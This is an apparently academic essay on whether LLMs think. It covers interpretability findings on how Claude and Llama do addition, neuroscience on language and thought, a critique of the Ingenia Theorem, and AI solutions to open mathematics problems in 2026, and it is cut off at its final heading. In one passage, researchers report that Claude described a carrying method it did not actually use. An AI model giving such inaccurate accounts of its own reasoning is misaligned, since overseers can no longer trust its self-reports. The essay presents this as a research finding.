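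Vannacci is right that nothing in an LLM is hidden in principle. With enough time, a person could work out any of its answers by hand from the parameters. But Jonas and Kording had equally complete access to a microprocessor, and the standard methods of neuroscience still failed to reveal how it worked. Reproducing one answer doesn't tell us which other questions the model will get right. A programmer can read the code of a short program that reverses digits and see which inputs it will handle correctly, but researchers have to run tests to find this out for an LLM. We may therefore know more about how an LLM came to exist than about how a brain did, and still know less about what one of its successes implies.

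### Whether a mechanical explanation rules out a psychological one

Even if researchers understood the whole procedure, it would not follow that the model lacks intelligence. Grzankowski and colleagues examine arguments that a model's causal history, meaning its training or the way it generates text, makes any mention of mental abilities superfluous. They say such an argument succeeds only if the mechanical explanation competes with the psychological one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is also the better explanation.

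A physical explanation of behavior often doesn't compete with an explanation in terms of beliefs. When a woman picks up an umbrella, a neuroscientist could in principle explain the movement by the activity of her neurons, and her friends could explain it by her belief that it will rain. Most people accept both. Some philosophers think a complete physical explanation leaves no causal role for beliefs, but their argument would apply to people as much as to machines.

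Next-token prediction also covers many different tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly means giving the answer to a sum, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" correctly means giving the conclusion of an argument. A model might learn to do these by reasoning or by some shortcut, and the description "it predicts the next token" is true in either case.

No machine could supply the evidence that Vannacci asks for, because a program's outputs always follow from its operations. Even a machine that everyone agreed was intelligent would never do anything that its mechanism didn't account for. People would fail the same test if neuroscientists ever fully explained human behaviour. One possible reply is that people are intelligent by definition, since the concept comes from them, but then it no longer matters that human behaviour lacks another explanation. The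 question becomes whether LLMs resemble people in the respects that make people intelligent, which the training rule does not settle.

The condition that the mechanical explanation be better is also hard to meet. The mechanical explanation is simpler because it assumes no mental abilities, but Grzankowski and colleagues object that it is uninformative because it fits any output. Debunking succeeded in the case of Clever Hans, a German horse that in the early 1900s seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to tiny movements of the questioner and failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst's explanation could be tested against the arithmetic explanation because it predicted failures that the arithmetic explanation did not. Saying that a language model predicts the next token gives researchers no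 such failures to look for, but saying that it matches the question to a memorised answer does, and they can test this by changing the task.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training can sometimes explain a behaviour away. Human writing is full of descriptions of conscious experience, so a model trained on it would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not it had any experiences. Training does not explain away a model's correct answer to a new problem in the same way, because the training text does not contain that answer.

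Other critics say that LLMs have the wrong kind of history for psychological explanations to apply to them. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model cannot write with any intention to communicate or any model of the reader's mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict what they write, or because human raters reward answers that suit them. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this. Bender and colleagues would also have to show that understanding requires one particular kind of history, and cognitive scientists have no settled theory to support that claim.

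### "Just a next-token predictor"

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, discuss claims that an LLM is "just" something simple, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls "Justaism". They reply mainly with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers", yet selection produced brains that can do physics. A simple objective can therefore produce a complicated system if complicated abilities help meet it.

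The analogy shows that a simple objective can produce a complex system. It does not show that next-token prediction has produced anything like thought, and Hussain and colleagues do not claim that it does. They acknowledge that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection of text, and that competition for resources may have mattered too. They also point out that some leading theories of the brain make prediction fundamental to human thought, so anyone who holds that prediction can't lead to thinking must also reject those theories.

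Describing language models as only next-token predictors is out of date. Developers still use most of their data and computing power for next-token prediction, but they then train most models further with reinforcement learning. Training on thousands of problems with checkable answers requires a model to do more than imitate text.

Some critics say that an LLM is just a machine, and that thinking is by definition something humans do. Hussain and colleagues call this logically valid but unproductive. Biologists learned a good deal once they were willing to ask whether other animals have emotions or self-awareness, traits many people had reserved for humans.

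Facts about how a model is built can support a claim about what it can't do, if they are specific enough. For example, a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, can do only a limited amount of computation per token. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer can't solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately. This justifies the claim that it can't solve certain problems without writing out the steps, but not the broader claim that it can't reason.

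### How one model adds 36 and 59

Researchers have recovered parts of some procedures that training produced. One of the clearest examples is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied their company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

A single neuron in an LLM usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. It has 30 million "features", each active only occasionally and often for something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others. They then tested this account by turning features up or down in the original model and checking whether its answer changed as expected.

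When Claude adds 36 and 59, it works along two routes at the same time.

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What the features pick up | Something near 36 and something near 60 | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 |
| What they conclude | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and the one closest to 92 is 95. The estimate of the size can therefore be quite poor, since anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the right answer. A worse estimate would make the answer wrong by ten.

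The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The trace showed the same two routes and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately. If so, a model's description of its own method is poor evidence about that method, however intelligent or foolish it sounds.

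Millière and Rathkopf think competence depends on how general and flexible a method is, so they would not deny that this procedure is real addition just because it is odd. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method must lack generality because people don't use it. A giant table of memorised sums would not count as competence, because it would be useless for any sum not in the table. They accept that we have to begin by comparing models with people, since human abilities are the ones we know, but they don't think a model should have to resemble people to have an ability.

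By that standard Claude does fairly well. It has memorised that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, as most people have. A table of 100 pairs of digits gives the last digit of any sum, whereas a table of complete answers would need 10,000 entries just for the numbers up to 99. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal Polymer. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model used the feature to predict that date. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

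This is good evidence that the model can add two-digit numbers in many settings, but it does not establish that the method works for numbers of any length. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites research that found LLMs often do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a robust algorithm. Claude's two routes could also be described as rules of thumb.

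Other models use related methods. Subhash's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reported that LLMs arrange numbers along a helix and add them much like turning the hand of a clock. In 2026 Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* described an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Llama gives each number a position on several circles. On a circle of 10, 4, 14 and 24 share a position. To add 6 and 8, Llama adds separately on each circle. The circle of 2 gives 0, the circle of 5 gives 4 and the circle of 10 gives 4, which together fit 4, 14, 24 and so on. Llama can distinguish these on a circle of 100, but that circle is too imprecise to reliably separate 14 from 13 or 15. Like Claude, Llama gets the answer by combining a rough estimate with exact remainders.

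Llama uses the same module for dates. Asked which month is six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. When the researchers altered the sum inside the network, the month in the answer changed.

The economist Brad DeLong, unimpressed by Anthropic's findings, wrote in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025) that a language model is "not reasoning, it's interpolation". He compared it to a kernel smoother, a formula that estimates an unknown value by averaging known values near it. But the comparison doesn't specify what counts as near. A reference to a chemistry journal and the sum 36 + 59 have almost no words in common, yet the model Anthropic studied processes them partly with the same feature. Much of what needs explaining is how training led the model to treat them as alike.

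The findings also count against the common inference that LLMs cannot plan ahead because they produce one token at a time. The researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude wrote the second line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Claude may not have planned, or the method may have missed it.

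### How much remains unexplained

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even those accounts capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their readable network is an imperfect copy of the model and leaves out attention, which moves information from one word to another, so the researchers took attention as given. Some experiments also did not turn out as they expected. For example, turning on features for unfamiliar names had seemed to make Claude decline to answer, but it was not enough to make Claude decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan.

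Researchers had not closed this gap by 2026. Llama's addition module sits in one layer of a model far smaller than the leading ones. The researchers had to amplify the module's signals to many times their natural strength to show that it affected the answers. Goodfire calls this account of the module "compelling, but incomplete". Nobody has a comparable account of how a model proves a new theorem.

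This ignorance limits both sides, because the unexplained part of a model may contain general methods of reasoning, a huge number of shortcuts, or a mixture. Lindsey and colleagues found a mixture when they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another went straight from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the model was using the two-step path.

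### Language and thought in the human brain

Another argument starts from neuroscience. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence that people use different parts of the brain for language and for thinking.

Some of this evidence comes from brain imaging. Researchers first locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during strings of made-up words. They then measure activity in the same areas during other tasks. The language areas respond to speech, writing and sign language, but show little activity during arithmetic, logic, reading computer code and working out what somebody else believes. Mathematics, logic and unfamiliar problems activate a separate group of areas called the multiple demand network, and thinking about other people's minds activates yet another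 group.

A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task requires. To test whether thought requires language, researchers study people with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke. Some people with severe aphasia can hardly produce or understand a sentence but can solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and judge what another person thinks. Other people with brain damage speak normally but reason poorly. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any form of thought tested so far. They acknowledge that a future test might find an exception, and that deaf children who grow up without a language develop some reasoning skills late.

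The evidence from patients is mixed. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* describes a test in which people sort cards by a rule they have to discover. Most patients found at least two of the six rules, but nobody with a severe loss of comprehension did. People who had mainly lost grammar often did well. The result fits the view that word meanings help with reasoning, but a large stroke can also damage nearby areas that reasoning depends on. One person who reasons well without language is therefore stronger evidence about whether reasoning needs language than many people who have lost both.

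*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* shows that imaging and patient studies can suggest different conclusions. Language areas become active when healthy people judge events in pictures, but two people with extensive damage to those areas could still understand such events. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull rejects the whole approach and argues that language creates thoughts. That argument is based on aesthetics and linguistic theory, and it would have to account for the patients who can still think. On balance, the evidence that adults can reason without language is strong.

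### From separate brain networks to language models

In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, applied this evidence to AI in an essay for The Verge. In the central passage, quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, he wrote that since human thinking is "largely independent of human language", "we have little reason to believe" that better models of language will match or surpass human intelligence. Futurism's headline, *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent*, makes a much stronger claim. Riley's argument doesn't support it, because having little reason to expect something is not a reason to think it will never happen.

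Riley uses "language" to mean both the words and grammar that the brain's language network handles and the writing that an LLM learns from, which includes proofs, recipes, computer programs and detective stories. A reader can tell from grammar that a number should follow "417 × 36 =", but not which number. To predict that number reliably, a model must have memorised the product or be able to work it out.

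rollofthedice2, in *The Larger Language Mistake*, a blog post replying to Riley, makes a similar point. Two systems can be separate in the brain while one of them carries information about the other, and Fedorenko and colleagues themselves write that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought. A model trained on the reflection might learn some of what produced it. Whether any model has done so depends on what is inside it.

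In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) tested six LLMs with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated which neurons were responsible for the difference. They then compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

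The team then disrupted the neurons that mattered for one task and measured the effect on the others.

| Neurons disrupted | Average fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Average fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

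In this experiment, models with disrupted language neurons made grammatical mistakes but could mostly still reason. The disruption did not come close to removing all language, so it was too small to settle Riley's claim that if you take language away from an LLM, nothing is left. But the experiment does show that training on text can produce separate machinery for language and for solving problems, much as the brain has. Kisako and colleagues found the same separation for arithmetic in five smaller models. The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a different circuit to spell the expression out without calculating it.

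A model may have separate machinery for reasoning tasks and still reason poorly. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that if models already separate language from other abilities and still struggle with those abilities, the separation is not enough to make them reason well. Han and colleagues locate the important neurons but don't show what they compute, so the neurons used for physics questions could implement a collection of shortcuts. The grouping of tasks was also partly guesswork, because nobody has tested many of them in a brain scanner.

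The neuroscience does support the narrower conclusion that fluency is weak evidence of reasoning. Some people speak well but reason badly, so good prose from a model does not show that the model has thought something through.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

Riley also argued that much human knowledge never gets written down. People know how to ride a bicycle or play an instrument without being able to explain it, and they learn by doing. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), a post from a robotics laboratory at Brown University, makes a related case. It describes LLMs as highly sophisticated "calculators" for words and rejects Alan Turing's idea that conversation by text alone is a sufficient test of intelligence. Elephants are a good example of intelligence without language, so writing sonnets can't be necessary for intelligence. Showing that it isn't sufficient requires an example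 of something that handles language well but isn't intelligent, and people disagree about whether LLMs are such an example.

The argument is strongest as a claim about particular skills. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a book, and there is little reason to think a model could learn to control one from text alone. The same reasoning does not show that a model cannot learn algebra from text. Even some knowledge of the physical world is available in writing. The models that Han and colleagues studied averaged 81% on tasks about topics such as what floats or dissolves. The researchers chose tasks that the models could do fairly well, so the figure does not measure physical understanding in general, but it is evidence against the claim that a system without a body can learn nothing about how objects behave.

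A stronger claim is that any real intelligence requires a body. Grzankowski and colleagues note that cognitive scientists disagree even about whether consciousness requires one, so a critic of AI can't treat this as established. The critic would also have to say what the body contributes. If it contributes feedback from the world, a model that runs a program and reads the error message already gets some. If it contributes movement and touch, engineers can connect a model to a robot and find out which abilities improve. If it contributes hunger, pain and the need to stay alive, a robot may not be enough, and the critic should say which tasks a system without them will fail.

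## Mathematical arguments that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Critics who argue from how language models are built have trouble saying which tasks the models will fail. A mathematical proof could support a much firmer claim about AI's limits. A proof that no method can learn human-like behaviour from data in a realistic time would apply even to models that developers have yet to try, and people could accept it without a full theory of intelligence.

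Such a proof would also support many informal arguments. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts these by the kind of limit they assert. Some critics, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, think no ordinary computer could match human thought. Penrose argues this from Gödel's theorems about what formal systems can't prove. But surprisingly many of the arguments are about learning. For example, LeCun holds that a system needs a model of the world to use language as people do. A large enough network could represent such a model in principle, so the dispute is about whether training would produce it.

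### What makes a problem intractable

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, n. The table compares one such rate, n³, with two that grow faster than any fixed power.

| Steps needed | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 2^√n | 1,024 | about 10^30 |
| 2^n | about 10^30 | about 10^3010 |

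A computer that performs a trillion steps a second would finish the largest n³ calculation here in one second, but it would need about 32 billion years for 10^30 steps.

Researchers can rarely prove that a problem is intractable. They usually show that it is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They do this with a reduction, which shows how to use a fast method for the new problem to quickly solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

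### An engineer with ideal resources

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a proof of this kind. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program could in principle produce human behaviour. They then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect flawless samples of that behaviour and use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet.

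Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and a situation is at most n bits long. The samples come from a distribution D, and Dr. Ingenia has room to store a program of at most K bits. In the problem that the paper calls AI-by-Learning, the task is to find a program A, within that size, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n).

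B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour is in B(s). The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random from B is in B(s), and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must do better than this. Dr. Ingenia only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning that for large n they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d.

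If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of ten in a given situation, a random choice would be human-like 1% of the time. If n is 100 and ε and δ are each 1/n², the program has to be human-like only 1.01% of the time, and the learning method has to find such a program only once in 10,000 attempts.

With unlimited time, Dr. Ingenia could test every program that fits in memory. But there are more than 10^301 programs of up to 1,000 bits, so the question is whether any method can avoid testing them all.

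### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction from the Perfect-vs-Chance problem. The solver receives samples that each pair an n-bit string x with a single bit y. The samples are guaranteed to fit one of two cases: either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. In the second case, the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 0.5 and n is 10,000, the advantage over a coin toss is about 10^−30.

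Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that distinguishing a perfect rule from no rule at all is NP-hard, and van Rooij and colleagues build on that result in four steps.

1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Run it many times, test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best.
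4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method should sometimes find one that beats chance. Even if each run had only a 1% chance of success, 500 runs would have a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If no program can beat chance, no run will find one. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which is supposed to be impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

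They conclude from it that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may seem human-like but will behave differently from people in a vast number of situations. They apply this conclusion to language, reasoning and other broad abilities as well as to whole minds. They argue that learning the abilities one at a time would not help, because if engineers could quickly train systems on the parts and join them, they would have a fast method for the whole, which their argument rules out.

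### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the reduction works, but for a different problem from the one the original paper describes. The original paper introduces D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the second step of the proof, the learning method receives samples from any distribution that a fast program could generate. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on those samples, in which case it could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

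The proof's appendix requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution", which makes the reduction valid. But the theorem then means that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, whereas the paper's conclusions require every fast method to fail on human behaviour. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known in broad terms since 1984 that some easily computed rules are not learnable. For example, a fast program can scramble its input with a cryptographic function so thoroughly that no known method could learn to predict the output, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn.

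In the standard mathematical model of learning, as Blanc, Koch and colleagues describe it, a method must succeed on every distribution, even those that no fast program could sample from. This requirement is reasonable for studying learning methods in general, but an AI developer only needs a method that works on data from people.

van Rooij and colleagues consider their theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because a real engineer would have worse data than Dr. Ingenia and a higher standard to meet. Those assumptions do make the task easier. But the formal problem also makes it harder, because Dr. Ingenia has to succeed wherever the samples come from. Real developers know that their data come from people who live in the same world and use a few thousand languages, and they can design their methods accordingly. Since the formal problem is easier in some ways and harder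 in others, it does not give a lower bound.

### Photographs that computers can already classify

Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by content. If the proof's situations were these photographs and its behaviours were their labels, the same mathematics would imply that no fast method can learn to classify the photographs. But researchers trained a network to do so in 2012.

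Language models pose a similar problem for van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible answer to a question, and current models give sensible answers far more often.

Neither example strictly contradicts the theorem, which concerns what happens as n grows without limit. A task can be intractable in general but manageable at the sizes people have tried. Guerzhoy therefore adds the task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is certainly easy at any size. The same argument would imply that this task is intractable too, so the argument must be faulty.

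### Hard problems with easy instances

A problem can be hard in general even though many of its instances are easy. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the solver gets a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false" and has to find out whether any assignment of true and false to the variables meets them all. SAT is NP-hard, but a computer can quickly solve any instance of 2-SAT, the version in which no condition has more than two parts. In 2-SAT, the condition "x is true or y is true" means that if x is false, y must be true. A program can therefore try a value for x, follow the consequences from one condition to the next, and check for contradictions.

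Learning from arbitrary data is hard, but we can't infer from this whether human behaviour is a hard case or an easy one. Similarly, knowing that SAT is NP-hard isn't enough to tell whether a particular SAT problem will be difficult to solve.

The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that complexity theory has practical implications for the limits of AI or people, since the theory's results mostly concern fully general solutions. That is too strong, because the security of online banking depends on problems whose typical instances are hard. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) says that AI and other advances have made many useful problems manageable in practice, while codes remain unbreakable. The Ingenia Theorem does not establish whether human behaviour belongs with the manageable problems or the hard ones.

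### Why a learner needs the right bias

A related argument draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that, averaged over all possible rules, no learning method predicts new cases better than any other. For example, there are 2^8, or 256, rules that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the eight possible strings of three bits. After a learner has seen the correct answers for four of the strings, 16 rules still fit. For each remaining string, eight of these rules give 0 and eight give 1, so the learner can only guess.

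A learner can do better if it favours some rules over others and the favoured rules suit the data. Computer scientists call this preference an inductive bias. A learner that tries simple rules first might find that every answer so far equals the first bit of the string, and predict that this will continue. It will do well where simple rules are common. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which check every part of an image for the same small patterns, such as edges. This design suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

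The Ingenia Theorem is harder to avoid than the no-free-lunch theorems. In the 256-rule example, most rules have no pattern to find. In Perfect-vs-Chance, one of the two cases guarantees that a short, efficient program fits the data perfectly, and the difficulty is finding it in time. A general preference for short programs would not be enough. A learner would need a bias that suits human behaviour specifically and makes the search fast. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find such a bias, but nobody has proved that it cannot exist.

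### The unproved assumption and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even for arbitrary data, the theorem rules out a fast learning method only if an unproved assumption is true. The procedure for solving Perfect-vs-Chance uses random samples and can occasionally give a wrong answer, so the theorem assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast solution even when a computer may use random choices and make rare errors. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, implies the better-known P ≠ NP, which is also unproved. Most computer scientists believe both.

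The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that an OpenAI system refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof in October 2026. The hypothesis held that any method for solving 3-SAT, in which each condition has up to three parts, needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. The refutation means that the exponent can grow more slowly than n. A method that took 2^√n steps would meet that description but still be much too slow to count as tractable.

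The refutation leaves P versus NP open and does not affect the Ingenia Theorem, which does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It does weaken the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that learning must require "astronomical" resources at human levels of complexity. NP ⊄ BPP rules out methods whose number of steps grows as a fixed power of n, but it allows a method that takes n^(log n) steps. With logarithms to base 2, the trillion-step computer would need about 20 seconds to run such a method at n = 100, although the task would be hopeless at n = 10,000. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had been the usual reason to expect much faster growth. Even with that hypothesis, the theorem would not have shown how large n has to be before learning becomes impractical, or how many bits describe a typical human situation.

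Guerzhoy also questions whether people who think that minds are physical should assume P ≠ NP in this debate. Evolution, a physical process, produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good objection to the broad claim in the paper's abstract, that creating systems with human-like cognition is intractable, but a weaker one to the theorem itself, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Guerzhoy's own point about 2-SAT also suggests a third possibility, that evolution may have solved an easy instance of a problem that is hard in general.

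### What a repaired proof would need

To repair the proof, someone would have to show that a known hard problem can be turned into the problem of learning human behaviour. Guerzhoy argues that this would require precise definitions of "human-like" and of the distribution of human behaviour. It is not enough that a fast program could generate the behaviour, because a fast program could also generate endless strings that no person would write. Human behaviour has much more structure than that condition requires. For instance, nearly all the moves people make in chess follow the rules.

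The proof was attractive because it seemed to establish a limit without a theory of intelligence. But repairing it with a full mathematical description of what people do in every kind of situation would require a large part of that missing theory.

Finding the description may be difficult too. Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *How hard is cognitive science?*, modelled the task of inferring which cognitive processes could have produced a system's behaviour. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites this work as proof that building theories of the mind is intractable. But the same doubt applies, since cognitive scientists want to explain human minds rather than arbitrary systems.

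Another possible repair is to find one part of human behaviour that provably cannot be learned quickly, which would avoid having to describe all of it. This could start from van Rooij and colleagues' observation that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If people really do carry out arbitrary computations, some of their behaviour might be as hard to predict as the output of a cryptographic function.

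Guerzhoy sees several difficulties with this. People can hold little in working memory, so they usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation. If the training data include those steps, a learner can study them one at a time, which may make the task much easier. If the data leave them out, the task may be unfair. No learner can predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but neither can other people, so this failure wouldn't show that AI falls short of human intelligence. People may also carry out only known algorithms or ones close to them, and the training data could include programs for many of these. A repaired proof would have to identify behaviour that is both impossible to learn quickly and important to human intelligence.

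*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeats the original conclusion without answering these objections and adds that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI.

Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable, and does not claim to have proved that a machine can learn human-like intelligence from data. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, people will see it working before a mathematician proves that such a system is possible.

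## Results outside tests and the claim that AI has reached human level

Several scientists and company leaders said in 2026 that human-level AI had already arrived. Some of the best evidence of what AI can do comes from mathematics, where AI systems have solved problems nobody had solved before. This evidence avoids some weaknesses of benchmarks, because a model can't have memorised the answer to an open problem, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on the prompt or harness that produced it.

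### Open problems solved in 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, since there is no official ranking. In the six months to early December 2026, people and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when they averaged less than one a year and never resolved more than four in a single year. AI found some of the recent solutions alone, and people found others with heavy help from AI.

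This count is better evidence than a company's account of its own successes, because no AI company chose the problems and those that AI failed to solve stay on the list. But mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which may not match how hard it is. The count also leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't give a success rate for any model.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 comes closer to doing so. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release contained papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 the company had given its model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Nobody had solved any of these problems before, so 6% is a better result than it would be on a school test. Each result took an average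 of only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

Gowers suspected that OpenAI's unit distance disproof needed only a short hint, beginning with the advice to look for a counterexample. If AI were good mainly at finding counterexamples, they should make up an unusually large share of its results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release, the share was 21%. The models' ability is therefore broader than finding counterexamples, although a general proof can also depend on a short hint.

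It is harder to say whether the models are creative. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a different kind of object from another field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding this trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative", and added that mathematicians themselves are said to have only a few tricks that they apply repeatedly. A sceptic could call the solutions recombination, since the trick was already in print. Both descriptions can be true, so the disagreement is partly about whether a new use for an old idea counts as creative.

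### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A program that checks Lean proofs rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how they found it or how confident they were, so a reader doesn't have to trust an AI model that wrote the proof.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If they mistakenly defined "prime" to include every whole number above 1, Lean would accept a one-line proof of a trivial statement. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others,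 which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

Checking a statement can be far easier than checking its proof. One of the October papers was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and Alpöge went on to prove in November. It showed that the zeta function has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The paper has 199 pages, but the Lean statement of the theorem has nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from a public library. A mathematician who reads those nine lines and runs the checker can be sure of the theorem.

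Lean can make it certain that a theorem is true, but it can't show how much of the credit belongs to the AI. Epoch AI, which keeps a list of open problems to track progress, counts one as solved by AI only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It left one solution out because the mathematicians involved couldn't separate their own reasoning from the model's. One of them thought it "practically impossible to draw a sharp line".

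When an AI system clearly deserves credit for a result, that result alone is enough to refute a sweeping claim about what AI cannot do, without further theory or testing. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the unit distance disproof and similar results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. These results refute the claim that no language model could make such contributions.

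### An attempt to invent a training method

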